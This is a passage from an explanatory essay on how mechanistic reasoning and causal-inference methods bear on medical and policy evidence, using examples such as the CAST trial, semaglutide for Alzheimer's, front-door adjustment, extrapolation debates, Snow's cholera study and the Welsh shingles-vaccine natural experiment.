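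The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on the drugs were dying. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), gives these deaths after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
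| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Howick cites an estimate that drugs of this type killed more people each year than died in action in the entire Vietnam War. The war figure presumably counts only American deaths.

The first step of the reasoning, that the drugs would suppress extra beats, was sound, since the trial included only patients in whom they had done so. The mistake was to infer that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. If the extra beats were merely a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have changed the number of deaths. But deaths rose, so the drugs must also have harmed patients in some way that the reasoning left out.

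The trial does not show whether suppressing the beats did any good. Rhythm disturbances killed 2.2 per cent of patients in the placebo group and 5.7 per cent in the drug group. The drugs might have prevented none of the deaths that would have occurred without them and caused the additional 3.5 per cent, or they might have prevented all of those deaths and caused the whole 5.7 per cent through another mechanism.

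In 1991 the investigators wrote that the mechanism behind the extra deaths was unknown. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues describe a likely one in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026). Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In heart muscle that is short of blood, the signal is already slow and uneven. Slowing it further can block it in some places, so that it circles back through muscle that has had time to recover and sets off a dangerous rhythm. Patients may have had no warning, since fainting and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about as common in the placebo group as in the drug group.

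Karakasis and colleagues use this mechanism to argue that doctors have applied CAST too broadly. The trial's patients mostly had recent heart attacks and weakened hearts, and many probably still had muscle that was short of blood. Flecainide may be safer for patients with stable disease. In one observational study of such patients, 9.1 per cent of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3 per cent of those on another class of rhythm drug. The researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, but since CAST, doctors have had good reason to avoid giving flecainide to their sickest patients, and the records may not include everything that influenced those decisions. In another study, patients with obstructed arteries did much worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on an alternative. The argument for wider use therefore depends on a plausible mechanism and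 observational data, and Karakasis and colleagues rightly say that prospective studies are needed before doctors change their practice.

### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, treats diabetes and obesity by imitating the hormone GLP-1. It also seemed a promising treatment for Alzheimer's disease. According to Clinical Trials Arena, several observational studies had found that people who took GLP-1 drugs for diabetes or obesity were less likely to develop dementia, including Alzheimer's.

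There were also several possible mechanisms. In Scientific American's *GLP-1 Pill Fails to Slow Alzheimer’s Progression in Clinical Trial*, the endocrinologist Daniel Drucker says that GLP-1 reduces inflammation in many parts of the body and that inflammation contributes to Alzheimer's. GLP-1 drugs also lower blood sugar, and high blood sugar is a risk factor for the disease. In animals, the drugs seemed to affect learning and memory.

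Small trials gave mixed results. *GLP-1 receptor agonists for Alzheimer’s disease* describes one with 38 patients, in which the brain's use of glucose declined over 26 weeks in the placebo group but not in patients taking liraglutide, an older GLP-1 drug. A larger trial called ELAD then tested liraglutide for a year. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists, metabolic syndrome, and Alzheimer's disease* reports that it found no significant improvement in the brain's use of glucose, its main outcome, or in patients' daily activities. Patients taking the drug did better on one secondary test of thinking. Because the trial measured several outcomes, this result was not much evidence of a benefit, but it was a reason to run a bigger trial.

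The manufacturer, Novo Nordisk, ran two bigger trials, evoke and evoke+, and the *Lancet* published the results in March 2026 as *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)*. Investigators randomly assigned 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's symptoms to a daily semaglutide pill or a placebo. All had tested positive for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in the disease. The main outcome was the change over two years on a dementia scale from 0 to 18, where higher scores are worse. Participants started at 3.7 on average.

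| | Change on semaglutide | Change on placebo | Estimated difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| evoke | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.08 (−0.35 to 0.20) |
| evoke+ | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.10 (−0.17 to 0.38) |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the trials were large enough to rule out all but a small benefit. The two differences average about 0.01 points, with an interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.20. The placebo groups worsened by about 2.2 points, so semaglutide probably did not slow the decline by more than about 8 per cent. By comparison, Science News' *GLP-1 drugs failed to slow Alzheimer’s in two big clinical trials* reports that the newest approved treatments slow it by about 30 per cent.

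Semaglutide reduced p-tau181, a form of the protein tau that is a standard marker of Alzheimer's, by about 10 per cent compared with placebo in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. It also reduced a marker of brain inflammation. A trial that had measured only these markers would have looked like a success, but patients' memory, thinking and daily functioning declined just as fast as they did on placebo. Either the changes in the markers were too small to matter, or the markers do not measure the part of the disease that causes the symptoms.

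The step that failed is harder to identify here than in CAST. *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties* calls the failure unsurprising because semaglutide barely enters the brain. Its concentration in the fluid around the brain is less than 0.1 per cent of that in the blood. This explanation is reasonable, but the markers in that fluid changed, so the drug had some effect there, perhaps indirectly. And if semaglutide can't help the brain because too little gets in, the lower risk of dementia that observational studies found among people who inject it must have another explanation, such as better control of their diabetes or confounding.

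Drucker says there are many reasonable explanations for the failure, including the dose, the form of the drug and the stage of the disease. He may be right, but having so many explanations also suggests that the original mechanism was vague enough to fit either result. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* treats the trials as a test of whether agreement between observational studies and mechanisms is enough to expect a drug to work in patients with symptoms, and here it was not. Defenders of the Russo-Williamson thesis could fairly answer that researchers had suggested a mechanism but never established one.

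### Prevention or treatment?

The main defence of the observational studies is that they and the trials measured different outcomes in different people. The observational studies mostly followed people with diabetes or obesity and recorded who was later diagnosed with dementia. The trials enrolled people who already had Alzheimer's disease and measured how fast it progressed. A drug could prevent a disease without slowing it once it has begun, just as giving up smoking helps prevent lung cancer but does not cure it.

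Stina Börchers, first author on a November 2026 review in *Science*, defends a version of this view in *Popular GLP-1 weight loss drugs linked to potential effects on brain health* (Gray, 2026). She thinks GLP-1 drugs are most likely to help people with obesity or diabetes whose cognitive problems are linked to treatable factors such as blood sugar and blood pressure, and that treatment may have to start before there is much damage.

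Some evidence counts against the diabetes part of this reply. The evoke trials found no strong sign of benefit among participants with type 2 diabetes. A trial of another GLP-1 drug, exenatide, found no cognitive improvement in people with both mild cognitive impairment and raised blood sugar. But everyone in these studies already had cognitive problems, so the results provide little evidence about prevention in people who are still well.

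If the reply is right, the observational studies may have found a real preventive effect, and the mistake was to assume that the same mechanism would work after symptoms appeared. If confounding explains the lower risk, for example because healthier patients were more likely to receive the newer drugs, semaglutide neither prevents nor treats Alzheimer's. The evoke trials cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, the pill does not usefully slow early Alzheimer's, and a fall in these biomarkers is not a reliable sign that patients will benefit.

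The failed trials should lower our confidence in prevention more if a drug that prevents the disease would probably also slow it. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that the drug prevents the disease, and assume that a drug that doesn't prevent it won't slow it either. If a preventive drug has a 30 per cent chance of also slowing the disease, the failed trials lower the probability of prevention to 41 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if that chance is 80 per cent. People who argued before the trials that one mechanism would both prevent and slow the disease should therefore have lost more confidence than people who always expected the drug to work only early. A randomised trial in people with diabetes but no symptoms would test prevention directly, though it would have to be large and last for years.

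### When the cause is a single gene

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed giving mechanisms more weight when a genetic disease has too few patients for a randomised trial. Some disease-causing variants occur in only a handful of people, or even one person. The FDA's draft guidance on treatments designed for such patients, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (February 2026), mainly covers gene editing and treatments based on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the rest of the cell.

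The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the draft keeps five criteria that FDA officials had published in a medical journal three months earlier. In outline, they are:

1. Researchers have identified a specific abnormality that causes the disease.
2. The treatment acts on that abnormality or something close to it in the causal chain.
3. Researchers know how the disease progresses without treatment.
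4. Tests confirm that the treatment reached or corrected its target.
5. Patients get better, or their disease takes a milder course.

The legal standard for approval still requires at least one adequate, well-controlled study and some confirmatory evidence, but the first study in humans could now be the main evidence. That study could also omit a control group if doctors can compare each patient's progress after treatment with the known course of the disease.

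Suppose a child's liver can't clear ammonia from the blood because of a single error in one gene, and doctors correct the error. Geneticists already know that this error causes the disease, whereas before CAST, extra heartbeats were known to predict death but nobody had shown that they caused it. Once enough cells have a working gene, no other cause could keep the disease going. Doctors can test whether the gene was corrected, or at least whether the liver has started to make the missing enzyme. Knowledge of the mechanism takes the place of a control group, but doctors still have to observe whether the child gets better.

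The usual course of a disease shows what would probably have happened without treatment. If only one untreated patient in a hundred improves, the chance that three treated patients would all have improved anyway is one in a million. If half of untreated patients improve, that chance is one in eight, and the same three recoveries would be weak evidence. This calculation assumes that the treated patients are otherwise like the earlier, untreated patients, which may be false if general medical care has improved since then.

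Mechanistic reasoning can still fail here. An editing tool may alter DNA in the wrong place and cause harm years later, which a short study of a few patients would probably miss. The disease may also have done permanent damage before treatment begins. The draft therefore covers collecting safety and effectiveness data after approval.

In *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a Penn LDI comment to the FDA, Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support the framework for patients with extremely rare variants. The draft requires developers to explain why a randomised trial is infeasible, but they point out that FDA leaders have publicly said the approach could extend to common diseases, which they worry would lower the agency's standards. Their concern seems justified, because common diseases usually have many causes and enough patients for a trial, and a plausible mechanism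 can mislead, as it did with semaglutide for Alzheimer's.

Ropes & Gray raise nearly the opposite doubt, that the FDA may be less flexible in practice than the draft suggests. In the preceding year, the agency had refused to approve several rare-disease treatments supported by similar evidence and had asked for more traditional randomised trials.

The framework is still only a draft, and its recommendations are not binding. The main comment period ended in April 2026. In October the FDA published a second draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), on how developers should apply for approval of individualised gene-editing treatments and manage them after approval. Comments on it were due by 27 November. Jensen (2026) describes the second draft as a way to approve treatments for different subsets of patients with the same disease, in *FDA unveils guidance for ‘plug and play’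 gene therapies*.

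## What knowledge of the intermediate steps adds

The doctors who prescribed encainide relied on a mechanism to predict its effect on deaths before anyone had measured that effect. When researchers do have data on the outcome, measuring an intermediate step can sometimes remove the bias from an unrecorded confounder. Knowing how the steps work can also help people judge whether a finding will hold elsewhere.

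### Estimating an effect despite an unmeasured confounder

Back-door adjustment needs data on the confounders, and nobody in the 1950s had measured Fisher's genotype. Pearl's front-door method instead uses a variable on the path from cause to outcome. His standard example assumes that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs:

- smoking → tar → cancer
- smoking ← genotype → cancer

Call the cause X, the intermediate step M and the outcome Y. The method requires three conditions:

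1. X affects Y only through M.
2. Nothing confounds X and M.
3. Holding X fixed blocks every back-door path between M and Y.

There must also be some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it.

Under condition 2, the observed relation between X and M is causal, so P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). The relation between M and Y is confounded, because the genotype opens the path tar ← smoking ← genotype → cancer. But adjusting for smoking blocks that path, which gives

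P(y | do(m)) = Σx' P(y | m, x') P(x')

Here x' stands for each value of X that we average over, as opposed to the value x that we set. Since X affects Y only through M, we can combine the two effects into the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(m | x) Σx' P(y | m, x') P(x')

Take an invented population of 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers:

| | Tar | No tar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 270 of 900 get cancer (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 290 of 1,000 (29%) |
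| Non-smokers | 15 of 100 get cancer (15%) | 45 of 900 (5%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |

The raw difference between smokers and non-smokers is 23 percentage points. The formula gives:

- P(cancer | do(tar)) = 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.225
- P(cancer | do(no tar)) = 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.125
- P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.9 × 0.225 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.215
- P(cancer | do(don't smoke)) = 0.1 × 0.225 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.135

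Smoking therefore raises the risk by 8 points. As a check, smoking makes tar 80 points more common and tar adds 10 points to the risk, and 80 per cent of 10 is 8. The other 15 points are the difference between smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar, which the method attributes to the genotype.

This attribution depends on condition 1. If there were no such genotype and smoke also caused cancer by some route other than tar, the same table would mean that smoking raises the risk by the full 23 points. The analyst could not tell which is right from any amount of data on these three variables, and so has to know already that tar is the only route.

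### Why the conditions are rarely met

Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, say that economists have been reluctant to use the front-door method because cases that meet its conditions are so hard to find. Even Pearl's own example may not meet them. Smoking could cause cancer in ways that don't involve tar, and a hazardous workplace could both leave tar in people's lungs and give them cancer. Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin applied the method to a job-training programme, using attendance as the step between signing up and later earnings. They acknowledged that the conditions did not hold, since people who attend may, for example, be more motivated than those who sign up and stay at home. Their estimates nevertheless came close to those from an experiment.

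Bellemare and colleagues looked for an intermediate step that depends on something close to chance. They used records of 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Passengers could get a lower fare by agreeing to share with a stranger, but about 30 per cent of those who agreed rode alone because the app found no match. Thrifty passengers may be more likely to agree to share and less likely to tip, and the data contain no measure of thrift. But among people travelling between the same two areas in the same two hours, thrift should not affect whether the app finds a match.

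After adjustment for fare, route and time, passengers who agreed to share a ride were 6.3 percentage points less likely to tip. Agreeing to share raised the probability of sharing by 68 points, and sharing lowered the probability of a tip by 1.15 points, so the front-door estimate of the effect of agreeing is a reduction of about 0.8 points (0.68 × 1.15). On this estimate, most of the correlation comes from differences between passengers who agree to share and those who don't.

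The remaining doubt is again about condition 1. Among comparable passengers who rode alone, those who had agreed to share were 5.5 points less likely to tip, and the method attributes all of this difference to thrift. But choosing the cheaper service might make people feel less obliged to tip, even if no one joins them. The 0.8-point estimate is therefore more convincing as the effect of actually sharing a car than as the whole effect of agreeing to share.

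The researchers needed to know some of the mechanism, specifically how the app matches passengers. They suggest the method could work in other cases where people choose a treatment but something close to chance decides whether it takes effect. For example, background checks sometimes miss a criminal record or report one that doesn't exist. If employers learn about records only from these checks, and the errors are random, researchers could estimate how much a record reduces a person's chance of getting a job.

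### Tracing the steps in a single case

These calculations need data on many people. Political scientists often want to explain a single event, such as a war or a change in the law, and one event can't produce a correlation. They can still study the steps that led to it through process tracing. The researcher works out what traces a mechanism would have left if it had operated, then looks for them in archives, interviews and news reports. Bennett and Checkel argue in *Process Tracing* that the method is particularly suited to developing and testing theories about mechanisms.

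Suppose a government drops a planned pollution rule, and a researcher suspects that lobbying by a chemical company was the reason. If so, the company almost certainly contacted the ministry before the decision. Political scientists call checking for such contact a hoop test, which a hypothesis must pass to survive. Passing it provides little support, since companies contact ministries all the time. A memo in which the minister tells officials to drop the rule to please the company would be a "smoking gun". Finding one would nearly prove the hypothesis, but failing to find one would barely weaken it, because few ministers write such memos.

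Beach and Pedersen, in *Process-Tracing Methods*, explain inferences like these with Bayesian logic. A piece of evidence supports a hypothesis if we would be more likely to find it when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. With invented figures, and a 50 per cent probability that lobbying was the reason before anyone looks, the results are:

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if lobbying was the reason | Chance of finding it if not | Probability that lobbying was the reason, if found | Probability if not found |
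|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact before the decision | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Memo from the minister | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The researcher has to estimate the chances in the second and third columns, and someone who already believes the hypothesis may estimate them generously. Different routes can also lead to the same outcome. If a budget crisis would have killed the rule anyway, even a complete trail of evidence from the company to the minister doesn't show that the rule would have survived without the lobbying. The researcher also can't learn from one decision how often lobbying succeeds elsewhere.

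### Supporting factors

Well-run trials leave a similar question open. Their results apply to the people who took part, but governments and doctors usually want to use them for other people. In her presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright (2012) distinguishes the claim that a policy "works somewhere" from the claim that "it will work for us". A good trial can establish the first claim, but getting from there to the second requires extrapolation, which Cartwright thinks people often do with too little evidence.

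One reason for caution is that most policies depend on other conditions to work. Mexico's Progresa programme, for example, gave mothers money if they attended prenatal care, had their children's nutrition monitored and sent them to school. About thirty countries adopted similar programmes, but Progresa's founder said that such a programme would obviously fail in many of the places that wanted one. Some of these places lacked the clinics that families would have had to visit.

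Cartwright represents these supporting factors with an equation for each person's outcome:

Y = a + bX + W

X is the policy, and W is the contribution of other causes. The coefficient b is what the policy adds for a given person, and it depends on the supporting factors. If X is 1 for people who receive the policy and 0 for the rest, an ideal trial measures the average of b among its participants. The same equation can hold in two places, but the average of b will differ if the supporting factors are more common in one of them. A correct trial result from one place would then give the wrong prediction for the other.

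Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined feeding and health measures with advice to mothers and covered rural areas with about 9 million people. World Bank evaluators attributed between half and three-quarters of the fall in malnutrition there to this and other nutrition programmes. The World Bank then used the Tamil Nadu programme as the model for a project in Bangladesh. After six years, the charity Save the Children found as much malnutrition in the project areas as elsewhere, although carers in the project areas knew more about how to feed children.

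The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) gives a possible reason. The project mainly advised women and girls, but in Bangladesh husbands and often mothers-in-law share decisions about food and health. A mother who has learned what her child needs may therefore be unable to act on it. Fieldworkers and women in the project areas said the same. If mothers in Tamil Nadu had more control over food, that control was a supporting factor that the programme there relied on but did not provide.

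The explanation is plausible, but the project had other problems. For example, more than 40 per cent of the children in its feeding programme were not malnourished. The feeding did improve children's nutrition, particularly among the worst nourished, so at least part of the Tamil Nadu model worked in Bangladesh. The evaluator agreed with Save the Children that the World Bank had made little effort to adapt the design to local conditions. By contrast, *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program* (Heaver 2002) lists intensive analysis before the design stage among the reasons for the Indian programme's success.

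### The transport formula

If researchers know which factor changes the size of an effect, and have measured it in both places, they can calculate what to expect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formula for this, where an asterisk marks the target population:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The formula takes the effect at each value of Z from the trial and weights it by how common that value is in the target population. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in young people and by 2 points in old people:

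- Trial population, 70 per cent young: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points
- Target population, 20 per cent young: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points

Applying the trial's average directly would more than double the benefit that the target population can expect.

The formula assumes that young people respond equally in both places and that old people do too. It can fail if Z is only a stand-in for the factor that matters. In an example based on one of Pearl and Bareinboim's, nobody records age, but everyone takes a language test. In the trial city, all the young people score low and all the old people score high, so the treatment seems to add 10 points for low scorers and 2 for high scorers. In the target city, 80 per cent of people score high, but we can't tell why from the scores alone. If it is because more of its people are old, the formula correctly gives 3.6 points. If the two cities have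 the same mix of ages and people in the target city learn the language earlier, the right answer is 7.6, the same as in the trial city.

Pearl and Bareinboim represent such differences in a causal graph by drawing an extra arrow into each variable that may work differently in the two populations. The graph for the first example has no extra arrow into recovery, which represents the assumption that people of the same age respond to treatment in the same way in both places.

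Pearl and Bareinboim say that extrapolation requires knowledge of mechanisms, but by this they mean knowing which structural equations differ between the populations. Even so, an analyst usually needs some idea of how the treatment works to justify leaving out an arrow, as with the soil fumigant.

Reweighting also fails if a factor helps in one place and does harm in another. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the example of extra teaching outside normal lessons. It may help students in one population get more out of school, while in another, students who need it may face stigma from classmates and do worse on tests. Counting how many students receive extra teaching in each place would not reveal this difference.

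### Comparing mechanisms without going in a circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed comparative process tracing as a way to check whether two populations are similar enough. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the population they can study, often laboratory animals. They then compare it with the mechanism in the target population, concentrating on the stages where the two are most likely to differ.

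His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould on food. Experiments showed that it causes cancer in several animal species, though some species are much more sensitive than others. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than other people, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which is a major cause of liver cancer. Researchers therefore wanted to know whether humans process aflatoxin in the same way as the animals that got cancer.

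This kind of comparison can become circular. To know that rats are a good model for people, we seem to need to know how aflatoxin affects people. But if we already know that, we don't need to study rats. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

Steel's answer is that partial knowledge of the target can be enough. Suppose the mechanism in animals is a chain:

aflatoxin → A → B → C → D → cancer

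Suppose also that any effect on cancer has to pass through D, which might be a particular kind of DNA damage. If researchers find that aflatoxin also produces D in human cells, they don't need to check A, B and C separately, because any differences at those stages did not prevent D. They still rely on the animal experiments for the last step, from D to cancer, so those experiments are not redundant. This answers the logical problem, although Julian Reiss questions whether the aflatoxin researchers avoided the circle.

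Finding D in human cells shows that aflatoxin can contribute to cancer in people, but not how many cases it causes. It also doesn't rule out another human mechanism that counteracts aflatoxin's effect.

Khosrowi argues that the method is less useful for predicting the effects of new policies. People had already eaten aflatoxin, so researchers could look for its effects. But suppose a government wants to know whether free bed nets will reduce malaria in a region that has never had them. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing instead. Existing data from the region can't show how many people would hang their nets. Handing out nets there would show this, but Khosrowi thinks it brings back the circle, because researchers could then measure the effect on malaria directly.

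He suggests asking residents and local experts what people would do with the nets, and testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes. He accepts that people may predict their own behaviour badly or say what they think will get them free nets.

A small pilot may be more useful than Khosrowi allows. A few villages and a few weeks may be enough to find out whether people hang their nets, while measuring the effect on malaria could take thousands of people and a whole season. An earlier trial elsewhere can then provide an estimate of how much hung nets reduce malaria. Suppose 80 per cent of households in that trial hung their nets and malaria fell by 40 per cent. If only 20 per cent of households in the pilot hang theirs, we might expect malaria to fall by about 10 per cent, assuming the benefit is proportional to the number of nets in use.

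### Does extrapolation show that causal claims need a mechanism?

Williamson uses extrapolation to defend the Russo-Williamson thesis. He says an approach based on evidence-based medicine would apply the results of good trials to a new population on the basis of weaker observational studies there. This sets a lower standard of evidence for the people who will receive the treatment. On his account, researchers need good evidence that similar mechanisms operate in both populations and that nothing in the new population cancels the effect.

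He supports this with decisions by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The agency concluded that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in humans, although no study had measured people's exposure to it and then recorded who got cancer. Its reasons were that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in animals and that there was excellent evidence of a similar mechanism in humans. D-limonene, a chemical found in citrus peel, causes cancer in male rats, but the agency did not extend the conclusion to people because a protein involved in the rats' kidney damage is found only in male rats.

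These are good examples of mechanistic evidence settling a question that studies of people had left open. But the critics Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson object that our understanding of mechanisms is often incomplete, and another of Williamson's cases supports their objection. DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, causes liver tumours in rats and mice. In 2000 the agency lowered its rating of the danger to humans because the mechanism in rodents seemed irrelevant to people. By 2011 researchers had found other ways DEHP might cause cancer, some of them relevant to humans, and the agency raised the rating again. As Williamson says, the agency based its ratings on the evidence about mechanisms, but for about a decade that evidence led it to rate the danger too low.

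In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010), the philosopher Francesco Guala praises Steel's method of tracing the steps as the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolations can do without it. For example, he thinks economists could apply laboratory findings to auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico while leaving much of the mechanism unexamined, as long as they had good reason to think it was similar in both settings. Williamson replies that his own account requires only evidence of similarity, which could come from how closely two species are related or from finding the same effect in many populations.

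This reply makes his account more plausible, but the requirement then excludes very little, as with his reply about well-run trials. If a drug has worked in twenty very different populations, we can reasonably expect it to work in the next one, even if nobody knows how it works. Williamson can call the twenty results evidence of similar mechanisms, but a critic could make the same prediction from the results alone.

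The argument also differs from the original thesis, because it gives researchers a reason to study mechanisms before they apply a finding to new people, but not to doubt that the cause operated in the people they studied. Williamson can fairly answer that the distinction rarely matters in practice, because trials usually exclude the very old, the very ill and pregnant women, whom doctors also want to treat. How much anyone needs to know about the mechanism then depends on whether they can test the effect directly in the new population. A government can try out bed nets in its own villages, but it would be unethical to feed people aflatoxin to see whether they get cancer.

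## Natural experiments

Economists and epidemiologists call it a natural experiment when an outside event or rule assigns a cause almost as if by chance. Researchers may then not need to run an experiment themselves, such as handing out bed nets in a few villages.

People's exposure to most causes varies for many reasons, some of which also affect the outcome. A natural experiment uses only the variation that comes from a source unrelated to people's other characteristics, such as their exact date of birth. Researchers then don't have to measure the confounders, because these should be equally common among the people whom that source made more likely to be exposed and those it made less likely.

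### Two water companies in London

During the cholera epidemic of 1854, two companies supplied water to the same part of south London. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company took its water from the Thames at Battersea, where the river carried London's sewage. The Lambeth Company had also used dirty water until 1852, when it moved its intake upstream. In many streets, both companies had pipes, and neighbouring houses had different suppliers because of a choice an owner had made years earlier.

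In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), the physician John Snow wrote that the two companies' customers did not differ in wealth, housing or occupation, and that most had never chosen their supplier. Snow and an assistant called at houses where someone had died of cholera to find out which company supplied them. When the residents didn't know, he tested the water for salt, since the Southwark company's water contained about forty times as much. These were the results for the first seven weeks of the epidemic:

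| Water company | Houses supplied | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 98 | 38 |

The death rate was more than eight times as high in houses with the dirtier water. Nobody had counted each company's customers in the streets that both supplied, so the table covers all the houses that each company supplied, including some in districts where it had no competitor. This weakens the comparison, but by Cornfield's argument, a confounder would have to be at least eight times as common among the Southwark company's customers as among the other company's to explain the difference. Snow suspected that something in sewage multiplied inside the body, but he didn't need to know what it was to make the comparison.

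### The instrumental-variable ratio

A house's supplier largely determined what water people drank there, but other outside events only make a cause more likely. During the Vietnam War, for example, the US government drew birth dates in a lottery to decide which young men to call up first, but some men with low numbers avoided service and some with high numbers volunteered. In 1990, the economist Joshua Angrist used the lottery to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings. The lottery number is an instrument, meaning a variable that shifts the cause and affects the outcome only through it.

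Let Z be 1 for men with low numbers and 0 for the rest, X be 1 for men who served, and Y be later earnings. Suppose there are three kinds of men:

- compliers, who serve if their number is low and not otherwise
- always-takers, who serve whatever their number
- never-takers, who avoid service whatever their number

Because a lottery assigned the numbers, each kind makes up the same share of both groups. A low number doesn't change whether always-takers and never-takers serve. If it affects earnings only through service, it doesn't change their earnings either. Any difference in average earnings between the two groups must therefore come from the compliers:

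E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0] = (share of compliers) × (average effect on compliers)

The share of compliers is the difference in how many men served, E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0]. Dividing by it gives the instrumental-variable ratio:

average effect on compliers = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[X | Z=1] − E[X | Z=0])

Suppose 35 per cent of men with low numbers served, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and that men with low numbers later earned $300 a year less on average. Dividing −$300 by the 0.15 difference in service rates gives −$2,000, so service cost the compliers an average of $2,000 a year.

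The derivation used four assumptions:

1. Relevance: the instrument changes how many people receive the cause.
2. Independence: the instrument is as good as random, so it shares no causes with the outcome.
3. Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the cause.
4. Monotonicity: nobody is a "defier", who would serve with a high number but not with a low one.

Data can confirm the first assumption directly. The fourth matters because defiers' effects enter the ratio with the opposite sign. If a treatment adds 1 point for the 20 per cent of people who are compliers and 3 points for the 10 per cent who are defiers, the ratio is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.1 = −1, even though the treatment helps everyone it affects.

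Guido Imbens and Angrist proved in 1994 that under these assumptions the ratio gives the average effect on compliers, which they called the local average treatment effect. It doesn't apply to men who would have volunteered anyway, who may gain more from a military career than men who served only because of the lottery. Researchers can't list the compliers, because they see whether each man served under only one lottery number. Two instruments for the same cause can give different answers that are both correct, because they change the treatment of different people.

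### Cut-offs

Many rules treat people differently on either side of a line. Suppose a college gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 60 in an exam. Applicants who score 59 are very similar to those who score 60, so a sudden difference in their later earnings is probably due to the scholarship. This method is regression discontinuity. The analyst fits one line to the people below the cut-off and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines where they meet the cut-off:

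Y = α + β₁D + β₂(W − c) + β₃D(W − c) + error

W is the score, c is the cut-off, and D is 1 for people at or above it. The coefficient β₁ is the jump in the outcome at the cut-off. When the rule changes only the chance of receiving a treatment, analysts use the cut-off as an instrument and divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in uptake.

The key assumption is continuity: without the rule, the average outcome would have changed smoothly through the cut-off. The assumption fails if a second rule uses the same cut-off, or if people can control who falls on each side, as when a teacher gives a favourite student an extra mark. Analysts can check whether unusually many people score exactly 60, and whether anything the scholarship could not have affected, such as parents' income, also jumps there. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, and may be wrong for someone who scores 90.

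### Changes over time

Another method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an outcome in a group affected by a new policy with the change in an unaffected group. Snow's book contains an early example. London had also had a cholera epidemic in 1849, before the Lambeth Company moved its intake.

| Districts of south London | Deaths in 1849 | Deaths in 1854 | Per 10,000 people in 1849 | Per 10,000 people in 1854 |
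|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall only | 2,261 | 2,458 | 135 | 147 |
| Both companies | 3,905 | 2,547 | 130 | 85 |

Deaths fell by 45 per 10,000 people in the districts where some houses received cleaner water and rose by 12 in the districts where none did. The estimated effect is −45 − 12 = −57, or 57 fewer deaths per 10,000 people. Any permanent difference between the districts, such as poverty, cancels out because the method compares only changes in death rates.

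The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the cleaner water, deaths would have changed by the same amount in both groups of districts. The usual check is whether deaths in the two groups changed in parallel in earlier periods, but Snow's two epidemics are too few for this check. Even when the groups have a long parallel history, something else, such as a new sewer, may have changed in only one group at the same time as the policy.

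### The Welsh shingles vaccine

Shingles is a painful rash that occurs when the chickenpox virus, which stays in the nerves for life, reactivates. People who have had a shingles vaccine are less likely to develop dementia, but people who get vaccinated tend to be healthier and wealthier to begin with. The vaccinologist Munro notes in *The truth about the shingles vaccine and dementia* that the flu vaccine looked almost as protective against dementia as the shingles vaccine in several datasets.

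An eligibility rule in Wales provided a better comparison. On 1 September 2013, the health service began to offer Zostavax, a vaccine containing a weakened live virus. People born on or after 2 September 1933 were eligible for at least a year, but people born earlier, who had already turned 80, never became eligible. In *A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia*, Eyting, Xie and colleagues (2025) used this cut-off to study the records of 282,541 adults without a dementia diagnosis when the programme began. The share who ever received the vaccine rose from 0.01 per cent among people one week too old to be eligible to 47.2 per cent among those one week younger.

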